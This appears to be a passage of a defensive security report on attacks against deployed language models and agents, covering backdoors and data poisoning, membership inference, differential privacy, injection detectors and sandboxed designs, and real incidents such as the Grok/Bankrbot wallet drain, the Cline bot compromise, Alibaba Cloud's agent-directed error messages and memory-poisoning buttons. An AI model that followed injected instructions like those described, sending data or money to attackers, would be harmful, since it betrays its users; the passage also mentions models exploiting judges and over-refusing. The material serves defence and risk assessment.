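Researchers have therefore built tools that inspect the model itself or try to reconstruct the trigger. Most of these tools assume an image classifier and a fixed trigger. One requires training thousands of models to learn how backdoored ones differ from clean ones. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a finding that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data.

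A company should at least test the version of the model it will run. Many companies compress a model's parameters to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well before compression and harmfully afterwards.

Voting can provide a mathematical guarantee against poisoning. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the models' most common answer. With 1,001 parts, 250 poisoned records can corrupt at most 250 models. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the right answer and give it to a wrong one, so the right answer is safe if it would otherwise lead by more than 500 votes. Few companies could afford to train 1,001 language models, and researchers have not yet extended such guarantees to very large models.

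### Removing records and limiting answers

The surest way to stop a model from leaking a telephone number is to delete the number before training. Ostrey could remove names, addresses and numbers from its tickets and still teach the model how staff answer complaints. Some identifying details will remain, since a description of an unusual garden may be enough to identify a customer. Removing duplicates also helps, although a fine-tuned model can leak records that it processed only once.

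A company can also restrict what an attacker sees. The most effective attack on fine-tuned models needs the probability of each token, so an interface that returns only text blocks it. Limits on the number of requests slow down attacks that collect thousands of answers, but an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Vassilev and colleagues advise caution with such limits because a determined attacker can often get round them. Neither measure changes what the model has memorised.

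### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares training on two datasets that differ in one record. Call the datasets D and D′, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Under differential privacy with small ε and δ, two datasets that differ in one record lead to nearly the same range of models, so the finished model reveals little about that record. The δ term allows for a small chance of a larger leak. The usual training method limits how far each example can move the parameters in one step, then adds random noise.

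A membership test amounts to choosing the set of models for which the attacker will answer "member". The definition therefore limits the test's true positive rate (TPR) for a given false positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, ε = 1 and a negligible δ limit the true positive rate (TPR) to 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. With ε = 8, the same calculation gives 2,981%, which imposes no limit because a rate cannot exceed 100%. *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives another inequality that also holds when δ is zero, 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε(1 − TPR). At ε = 8, it lowers the limit only to 99.97%.

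The guarantee also limits how certain the attacker can become. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives a bound showing that, when δ is zero, access to the model can multiply the odds that a record is a member by at most e^ε. In the earlier clinic example, each resident had a 1% chance of being a patient before the attack, or odds of 1 to 99. With ε = 1, the odds rise to at most 2.7 to 99, or a chance of about 2.7%.

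The next table lists these limits alongside the accuracy lost by two language models with about 1 billion parameters. The accuracy figures come from *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) and are for sorting news stories by topic. The limits assume a negligible δ.

| ε | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Highest chance that a clinic resident is a patient | Accuracy of Llama 3.2 | Accuracy of VaultGemma |
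|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 77.1% | 83.9% |
| No differential privacy | 100% | 100% | 90.1% | 90.7% |

Most of the accuracy loss came from using differential privacy at all. Tightening ε from 8 to 3 reduced accuracy by less than two further percentage points and made an almost meaningless guarantee meaningful. The loss was much larger on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 79.5% to between 46% and 48%, and VaultGemma's fell from 59.9% to between 36% and 38%, only slightly above the one-third expected from guessing.

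Real attacks may fail even when a differential privacy guarantee is weak, because the guarantee covers the worst possible attacker. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) cites a growing literature comparing such guarantees with the success of known attacks. The US Census Bureau used a weak guarantee, ε = 19.61, for its 2020 data. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also measuring leakage directly, for example by adding unusual fake records to the training data and checking whether an attack can find them.

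Developers can also apply differential privacy to pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes what was then the largest openly released language model trained this way from the start. Its developers found no memorised training text in their tests, but the model was less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

A company should check δ as well as ε. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) considers a limit equivalent to ε = 0 and δ = 0.1. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this limit alone would allow an attacker to find up to 10.1% of members. A different measure of the same training runs lowered that maximum to 0.92%, so the runs were much safer than the first limit alone showed.

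The guarantee holds however many times an attacker queries the model, because it covers the finished model and anything computed from it. Retraining on the same records does weaken it. If Ostrey released a new model every month, each with ε = 1, the simplest calculation would give a total ε of 12 after a year.

The guarantee also holds if a company fine-tunes a doctored model, since the definition puts no condition on the starting parameters. It fails if the attacker has also tampered with the training code. It does not stop model extraction, and researchers have found that it does not reliably hide facts about the dataset as a whole.

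### Why the guarantee fades against poisoning

Differential privacy limits poisoning because one bad record can't change the model much more than one good record can. With k poisoned records, the definition applies k times. If δ is negligible, the result is

P(attack works with the poison) ≤ e^(kε) × P(same behaviour without it)

Suppose a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of behaving as the attacker wants. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a single poisoned record can multiply that chance by at most 2.7, to 2.7 in a million. Ten records can raise it to at most 2.2%, and with 14 the limit exceeds 100%. With the 250 documents from the pretraining study, the maximum factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits. To keep the factor for 250 documents at 2.7, the developer would need ε = 0.004, which would require much more noise.

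With 250 documents, the guarantee no longer puts a useful limit on the attack's success, though the attack could still fail because the noise might weaken the backdoor. The privacy guarantee weakens in the same way for someone who appears in several records. A customer with five tickets has a factor of e^5, or about 148, unless Ostrey treats all of that customer's tickets as one record.

### Training a model to rank instructions

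Developers can teach a model to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with its GPT-5 Mini model. Instructions from the model provider rank highest, followed by those from the application developer, the user and finally text returned by tools. The model should follow an instruction only if it is compatible with higher-ranked ones.

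The training tasks were simple, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them after each failure. A short program checked whether GPT-5 Mini had followed the higher-ranked instruction. The team used programs rather than another model as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

Models can also learn to refuse too broadly, such as rejecting every request that mentions a password. The team therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the score for resisting attacks rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

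OpenAI then paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of their assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one. When another copy of the retrained model checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%. The retrained model also resisted every attack in a fixed set of indirect injections, while the original resisted 44% of them. Its score for matching users' preferences fell from 46% to 40%.

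Training has not solved prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models now resist almost all attacks in fixed tests, but none of the models tested was fully robust. The paper recommends several layers of defence.

### Detectors and checks on answers

An injection detector reads incoming text before the main model does and either blocks it or removes the suspicious parts. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that several detectors that did well against fixed attacks became much less effective when attackers adapted to them. Detectors can also block text that the assistant needs. When nobody was attacking it, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini completed 77.2% of its tasks without the detector PIGuard and 47.4% with it.

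Ordinary software can check the model's answers instead. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine sets of defences with more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

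Such a filter works well for a password, because the software can look for an exact string. A supplier contract is harder to protect, since the model could describe its terms in new words. The filter also has to cover every channel the assistant can use to send information, because checking only the text on the employee's screen would not stop the assistant from sending the same information by email.

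### Designs that limit what an injection can do

A company can design the system so that an injected instruction has little effect even if a model follows it. In CaMeL, one model plans the work and another reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model writes a program from the user's request before the other model reads any outside data. The program determines which tools the system uses and in what order. The reading model can fill in values but cannot add steps. The system also checks where each value came from before passing it to a tool.

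At Ostrey, an employee's request to summarise the morning's email would produce a program that fetches the messages, has the reading model summarise them and displays the result. An instruction planted in a message could make the summary false, but it could not make the assistant open a contract or send an email, because the program has no step for either.

Other designs restrict the agent differently. Progent limits which tools the agent may use based on the user's request. DRIFT does something similar and adds a model that looks for conflicting instructions. ROPE allows sensitive values, such as a payment address, only if it can trace them back to the user.

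Ma and colleagues compared these designs with several detectors. The table shows how often agents finished their tasks when nobody was attacking them.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini, ordinary tasks | GPT-4o mini, ordinary tasks | GPT-4o mini, open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 50.9% | 47.4% | 1.7% |
| DataFilter (removes suspicious text) | 71.9% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
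| Progent | 73.7% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| CaMeL | 52.6% | 26.3% | Not tested |
| ROPE | 66.7% | 59.6% | 43.3% |

CaMeL was the most secure defence tested. Across five models, no more than 1.8% of attacks succeeded against it, even when the attacker adapted. But it also made agents complete fewer tasks, and using a more capable model did not always reduce that loss. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 38.6%. ROPE preserved more of the agents' usefulness in these tests, but some of the researchers who ran them also designed ROPE.

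Open-ended requests show why security and usefulness conflict. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, the agent has to take instructions from the page. With no defence, a fixed attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action open, compared with 43.3% where it specified every detail. For open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT often allowed the agent to use only tools that read data, which blocks the attacker but also stops the agent from doing the work. Ostrey could avoid part of the problem by having employees name the action they want.

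Some evidence counts against secure designs. *INFUSE* (2026) reports tests of Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL on agents that type commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, and Progent cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured. Only extra training of the model gave a measurable improvement. These results apply to the adapted versions, not the original designs. The defences may work less well on these agents because a rule can allow "pay this bill" and forbid "send this file" when these are separate tools, but a command line can do both.

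For agents of that kind, the restriction may work better in the computer's operating system, which can block an action regardless of the text that led to it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, which works this way. In its developers' tests, Argus stopped attacks more than 15 times as often as defences that only added warnings to the prompt, and was about as useful. CaMeL was nearly as secure but completed considerably fewer tasks.

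A company can separate dangerous kinds of access without any of these research systems. Ostrey could use one assistant that reads the inbox but cannot open contracts, and another that searches contracts but never reads outside text. It could also allow email only to addresses staff have approved. That rule would also stop a doctored model from emailing the contract, because it applies no matter why the model tried to send it.

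### When defences get in each other's way

A log that stores the model's whole context helps a company trace an injection, but it also copies emails, contracts and salary files, often without the permissions that protect the originals. The intruder at Together AI took customer prompts that the company had retained from testing. Ostrey could reduce this risk by logging the full text of outside emails but only a reference number and hash for each internal document. An investigator with permission could then look up the original. Keeping logs for a shorter time also helps, although a company may then be unable to trace an attack it discovers late.

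Recording where data came from conflicts with removing personal details. If Ostrey deletes every customer's name, it can't tell whether 90 suspicious tickets came from one person. It could replace each name with a code and keep the list of codes elsewhere, but that list would need protection.

Hiding token probabilities makes membership inference harder for attackers, but also for an author who wants to check whether a developer trained a model on their book. Using another company's injection detector gives one more supplier access to every prompt. Vassilev and colleagues say that removing harmful text from the training data may make a model worse at recognising such text later.

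Defences against the same attack can also interfere with each other. Guo and colleagues added several safeguards to GPT-5 Mini, such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction or having a second model rewrite the answer. Most of them helped the original model. After the model was trained to rank instructions, the safeguards helped less and reduced its general ability more, and some made it less resistant to attack. The monitor that checked each answer did little against fixed attacks but slowed an attacker that kept learning. A company should therefore test its defences together, on ordinary work as well as attacks.

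### Who can fix what

The developer of a model controls its pretraining, and the company deploying it controls most of what it can reach.

| Problem | What the model's developer can do | What the deploying company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data or a doctored model | Track and filter sources, publish hashes | Choose the supplier, check hashes, limit the model's actions |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Little, unless it runs the fine-tuning | Limit each person's contribution, keep an earlier version of the model |
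| Leaks of pretraining data | Remove duplicates and private details, use differential privacy | Little |
| Leaks of fine-tuning data | Offer private training, hide token probabilities | Remove private details, use fewer training passes, limit who can query the model |
| Prompt injection | Train the model to rank instructions, repair flaws in its own applications | Separate access, restrict tools and destinations |
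| Planted documents and memories | Train the model to point out conflicting sources | Control who can add or save text, confirm important facts elsewhere |

When a company buys a finished application rather than just a model, the vendor controls more of the protection. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits requests to outside servers so that an injection has fewer ways to send data out. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a way past it through a feature for previewing web pages. The flaw was in the application around the model, so training the model to resist injections better would not have removed it. Customers could decide whether to turn on Lockdown Mode and what private data to put in ChatGPT, but only OpenAI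 could fix the preview feature, which it did on 18 September 2026.

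## Which of these attacks should a company worry about most?

A company whose AI system reads outside text and can act on it should usually worry most about indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection has caused a few confirmed losses, mostly small, while no loss from a poisoned model or membership inference is publicly known. But the order depends on the system. For a public model fine-tuned on patient records, leaks of the training data matter more than injection.

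### What has happened outside the laboratory

News reports about attacks on AI mix four kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, researchers attack a system to see what is possible. A disclosed flaw is a weakness that someone found in a real product, whether or not anyone used it. In an attempted attack, someone tried to manipulate other people's AI systems, but nobody has shown that it worked. In a confirmed loss, a victim lost money, data or control of a system.

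| Case | Attack | Kind of evidence | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Prompt injection | Confirmed loss | Tokens worth $150,000–200,000, about 80% of them later returned |
| Cline, February 2026 | Indirect injection, very probably | Confirmed loss of control | An unwanted program on users' computers |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Indirect injection | Disclosed flaw | None known |
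| Fake software documentation, 2026 | Indirect injection | Attempted attack, which worked on some models in tests | None known |
| Alibaba Cloud's error messages, December 2026 | Indirect injection | Attempt to collect data | None known |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, 2026 | Memory poisoning | Attempted attacks | Unknown |
| Propaganda in a public web archive | Data poisoning | Attempted attack | Unknown |
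| Membership inference on language models | Membership inference | Demonstrations only | None known |

The largest confirmed loss in the table involved two AI agents and a cryptocurrency wallet. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker used a Morse code message on the social network X to trick Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, a payment agent, into transferring 3 billion tokens. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* adds that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that enabled the agent to make transfers. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account alone controlled it, so anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could move the money. About $30,000–40,000 is still in dispute.

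Cline, which makes a coding agent, lost control of part of its software distribution. In December 2025 it set up an AI bot to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on its GitHub page. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that any GitHub user could open an issue and that the bot could run commands. An attacker who put instructions in an issue's title could therefore run commands on the machine that handled it.

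That machine had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the process that built new releases every night. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then plant replacements for the nightly process to load. That process had access to the keys for publishing Cline's software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within 30 minutes, but while replacing its keys, it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed key active. Eight days later, someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Users downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to the security company StepSecurity (The Hacker News, 2026).

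Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data. Its account explains how an injection could have exposed the key but does not include the planted issue itself, so it is a strong inference that an injection exposed the key. The harm was low mainly because of what the intruder chose to install. The intruder could have used the same key to deliver a program that stole passwords.

### Attempts are rising, but most are crude

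Google searched Common Crawl, a public web archive, for phrases typical of prompt injections, had a model judge the purpose of each match, and checked the results by hand. Most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute number. The few that tried to steal data or delete files were mostly experiments or pranks.

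Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes the same kind of attack as already "actively weaponized". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, not by what happened. Its main example is a page selling "military glasses", with hidden text instructing AI advert checkers to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an advert checker in use.

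Google's scan covered public web pages, not email or private documents. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) draws on prompts that the company monitors. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts observed. Check Point, which sells AI security products, takes this as a sign of more indirect injection, because text planted in documents or aimed at agents tends to be longer. That is plausible, but the figure is not a count of indirect injections, and a detection does not mean that the attack worked.

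Criminals can now buy tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes subscriptions, sold on closed forums from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. One sample was an ordinary-looking non-disclosure agreement with a hidden command to send all spreadsheets to an outside address. Antivirus programs did not flag it, although Proofpoint doubts that an AI agent would read the part of the file that contained the command. The calendar invitations may be more effective because the victim's calendar adds them automatically, so an assistant may read the instructions even if the victim never accepts the meeting.

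Proofpoint, another security vendor, also says that most reports of prompt injection still come from researchers. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. The advertised price of these tools suggests that somebody thinks there is a market for them, but it doesn't show that they work.

Some criminals have already set traps for AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, the attacker used a fake documentation page for a programming library to tell agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, with instructions for paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and the agent made the payment when running on four of them.

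The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained instructions for agents to treat it as the real one. Two models accepted it as legitimate, but neither did when Zscaler also supplied the genuine site for comparison. A company could therefore give its agent a list of the real web addresses of its bank and suppliers.

Injected text can also come from a supplier the company trusts. On 2 December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how a developer found, after about an hour of normal use, that some requests returned instructions for the agent to provide the computer's login name, its internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's own task and instructions.

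Alibaba Cloud said the messages were a security measure against suspected automated abuse and that it would stop sending such messages as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer later got the same text from a single request. There is no evidence that any agent sent the data. The messages came over a connection with a valid certificate, so checking the sender's identity would not have shown that they were unsafe.

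### Planting content for AI systems to absorb

Ordinary businesses have already tried memory poisoning. Microsoft (2026) reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, written to plant a recommendation in an AI assistant's memory. The prompts were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons is advertised as a way to gain a "presence in AI memory".

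These prompts get round a defence against ordinary injections. The text arrives as though the user had typed it, so a model trained to rank instructions treats it as a user instruction rather than untrusted web content. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several earlier attacks on its own assistant no longer work. It did not measure how often the planted recommendations changed a later answer. Even a slight bias in the assistant's advice could be expensive for a company choosing a software supplier.

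States are the most likely source of deliberate data poisoning so far. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of propaganda, probably in part so that AI models will learn from them. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, found that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

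This shows that the material reached a common source of training data, but it doesn't show that a model learned from it. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT with a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

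DFRLab also did not test whether a model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence would repeat the article's claims to an ordinary user. RT may simply have written the article for human readers. A company in a politically sensitive business has some reason to check what a model says about it, but these findings do not show a hidden backdoor or a financial loss.

### Why poisoning would be undercounted

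An injection leaves text that someone can find, such as an email or a web page, but a backdoor doesn't. When a backdoor acts, the result may look like an ordinary model mistake. The company that notices the mistake usually has no access to the training data, and the developer that does may never hear about it.

An attacker may also plant text a year or more before a developer trains on it, and the original page may be gone by then. DFRLab faced a typical problem with the Pravda pages, because no sufficiently large open model had trained on recent enough data to test.

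The lack of known cases proves little about how many backdoors exist. If each backdoor has a small probability q of becoming public, seeing none is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 3/q backdoors. That limit is about 3,000 if one in 1,000 becomes public, and just under 30 if one in ten does. Nobody knows q, so there could be a widespread hidden problem or no problem at all.

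Membership inference would also be hard to notice. The attacker's requests look like ordinary use, and if the developer has published the model, the attacker can run the whole attack on their own computer. Someone an employer rejected after such an attack might never learn why. Still, no real attack of this kind on a company's language model is publicly known.

Private data does leave companies in simpler ways than being recovered from a model's parameters. The decoy secrets that Dragos planted in prompts were stolen from AI providers. Employees also paste material they shouldn't into prompts. Check Point found that the share of prompts with a high risk of exposing sensitive data rose from 2% to 4% in a year. In business services it was 5.91%.

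### How official and industry bodies treat these attacks

OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, supply-chain weaknesses third, and data and model poisoning fourth. Problems with RAG search, including planted documents, are eighth. A separate OWASP list for agents, published in December 2025, ranks "agent goal hijack", which includes prompt injection, first, the supply chain fourth, and memory poisoning sixth.

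These lists reflect the judgment of many practitioners, but they cannot rank the risks for a particular company. Their categories also overlap. For example, stealing a contract through a prompt injection in an email falls under the first two headings in the 2025 list.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or in medical devices, to make them resistant to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not rank these attacks. It also does not mention prompt injection by name, though prompt injection probably counts as an input designed to cause mistakes.

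Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Ostrey's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the company can't rely on the Act when deciding what to protect.

### Injection first or poisoning first?

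Google calls indirect injection a top priority for the security community, and OWASP ranks prompt injection first. The main reason for concern is that anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can attempt an attack. More capable agents are also better targets, because an attacker who misleads them can get them to do more. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated.

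DFRLab argues for taking poisoning more seriously. If a chatbot finds propaganda through a web search, its operator can block the website. If the model learned the propaganda in training, DFRLab says, the only remedy is to retrain it at great expense. One poisoned model can also affect every company that builds on it.

Practitioners quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) make a similar argument about agents. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, stresses that an assistant may act on a planted memory weeks later.

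DFRLab somewhat overstates the difficulty of repair, since further training can weaken some backdoors. It also found that the success of poisoning varied greatly and often depended on chance, such as how the attacker had built the website. The argument that poisoning is worse because it lasts is sound but incomplete. An attacker can use a ten-second prompt injection to steal a contract, and that loss is permanent. The lasting effect of poisoning also matters less if the attack rarely succeeds.

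The two sides are therefore mostly focusing on different things. Those who rank prompt injection first emphasise how likely an attack is, while their opponents emphasise how long it lasts and what it costs to repair. A company has to combine all three factors for its own system.

### A method for ranking the risks

A company can start by listing who can write to the system, who can query it and who can read its output. It can then rule out any attack that needs access no untrusted person has. The next table does this for Ostrey's assistant and two other fictional systems. One is a model that a clinic fine-tuned on the notes of 1,000 patients and then published for other clinics to download. The other is a software company's coding agent, which reads public code and issues, runs commands and can publish the company's releases.

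| | Ostrey's assistant | Clinic's public model | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Anyone who emails or files a ticket, suppliers, the model's vendor | Clinic staff and patients through the notes, and the publisher of the original model | Anyone who posts an issue or publishes code that it reads, and the model's developer |
| Who can query it | Staff with a login | Anyone | The company's programmers |
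| Who can read what comes out | Staff, and anyone it emails | Anyone | The programmers, and any server it can contact |

The second step is to estimate four things for each remaining attack: the chance that it succeeds in a given year, the damage, the time until someone detects it, and the cost of repair. They combine into an expected yearly loss:

expected loss = p × (h + g × t + r)

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds in a given year, h is the immediate damage, g is the damage per week until detection, t is the number of weeks until detection, and r is the cost of repair. All the figures below are illustrative and are meant to show which assumptions determine how the attacks rank.

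#### Ostrey's assistant

| Attack | Chance in a year | Damage before detection | Repair | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected email sends out a contract | 5% | $200,000 at once | $20,000 | $11,000 |
| Forged bank notice in the shared documents | 4% | $10,000 a week for 6 weeks | $5,000 | $2,600 |
| Employee overrides the rules to read salary files | 3% | $50,000 at once | $10,000 | $1,800 |
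| Altered tickets teach the model to promise refunds | 1% | $1,000 a week for 26 weeks | $30,000 | $560 |
| Contractor identifies or extracts tickets | 0.5% | $40,000 at once | $30,000 | $350 |

Indirect injection ranks first by a wide margin, mainly because the assistant can send a valuable document to a stranger. The 5% chance could come from ten attackers a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success (1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%). Ostrey can estimate the 0.5% by testing its assistant, but no benchmark measures how many attackers it will face. With two attackers instead of ten, the chance would be about 1% and the expected loss $2,200, slightly less than for the forged bank notice.

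Ostrey could also change the ranking by allowing email only to approved addresses and blocking outside images. The chance of losing a contract might then fall to 0.5% and the expected loss to $1,100, which would make the forged notice the largest remaining risk. The best response to that risk, which costs almost nothing, is for staff to phone the supplier on a number they already have before changing any bank details.

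#### The clinic's public model

| Attack | Chance in a year | Damage before detection | Repair | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone identifies patients or extracts their notes | 2% | $2 million at once | $100,000 | $42,000 |
| A backdoor or altered notes produce bad medical advice | 0.5% | $20,000 a week for 52 weeks | $100,000 | $5,700 |
| A user overrides the model's restrictions | 50% | $2,000 at once | None | $1,000 |
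| Indirect injection | 0% | None | None | $0 |

Privacy attacks rank first here, although they are last on Ostrey's list. The most effective attack on fine-tuned models requires only the clinic's model and the original it was built from, and the attacker can download both. The damage estimate is based on an assumed $2,000 of harm to each of the 1,000 patients. The repair cost covers warning them, since the clinic can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Indirect injection scores zero only because the clinic's own service gives the model no outside documents or tools. Another clinic that connected the same model to its email would need its own ranking.

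No known real attack supports the 2% figure. But the privacy risk would remain the largest unless the chance were below about 0.27%, where its expected loss would equal the $5,700 for poisoning. The clinic might get below that by keeping the parameters private, removing identifying details before training and returning only text. At 0.2%, the expected loss would be $4,200.

The order also depends on whose harm the clinic counts. If it counted only its own legal costs, say $100,000, the expected loss from privacy attacks would drop to $4,000 and poisoning would come first, even though the patients would be in the same danger. A company that counts only its own costs when ranking risks to other people can easily put the wrong risk first.

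#### The coding agent

| Attack | Chance in a year | Damage before detection | Repair | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an issue or web page | 20% | $100,000 a week for 1 week | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Backdoor in the model | 0.5% | $100,000 a week for 40 weeks | $150,000 | $20,750 |
| Planted settings file that the agent loads in every session | 3% | $100,000 a week for 4 weeks | $50,000 | $13,500 |
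| Membership inference or extraction | 0% | None | None | $0 |

Injection is far more likely to succeed here than against Ostrey's assistant, because anyone can post an issue and the agent's normal work is to run commands. In the Cline incident, the company removed the altered package within eight hours, so quick discovery is believable, though other attackers may be quieter. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. The company using the agent has not trained the model on private code, so its parameters contain no private records to extract.

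The backdoor is 40 times less likely than the injection, but it is a close second because it stays hidden for so long. It would come first if detection took 59 weeks instead of 40, or if its yearly chance were 0.73% instead of 0.5%. Existing evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish between those two chances, so the company should treat the top two risks as roughly equal. It should also consider the worst case, because the size of a single loss can't be seen in an average. In this example, a successful injection costs $150,000 and a backdoor costs $4.15 million, which might close a small firm.

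The company also doesn't have to choose its defences in the order of the table. Suppose taking away the agent's publishing keys and limiting the servers it can contact would halve the weekly damage from all three attacks, reducing the total expected loss by $26,000. An injection detector that halved the chance of the first and third attacks would save $21,750 and do nothing about the backdoor. At the same price, the restrictions would be the better purchase, even though the detector targets the attack that ranks first.
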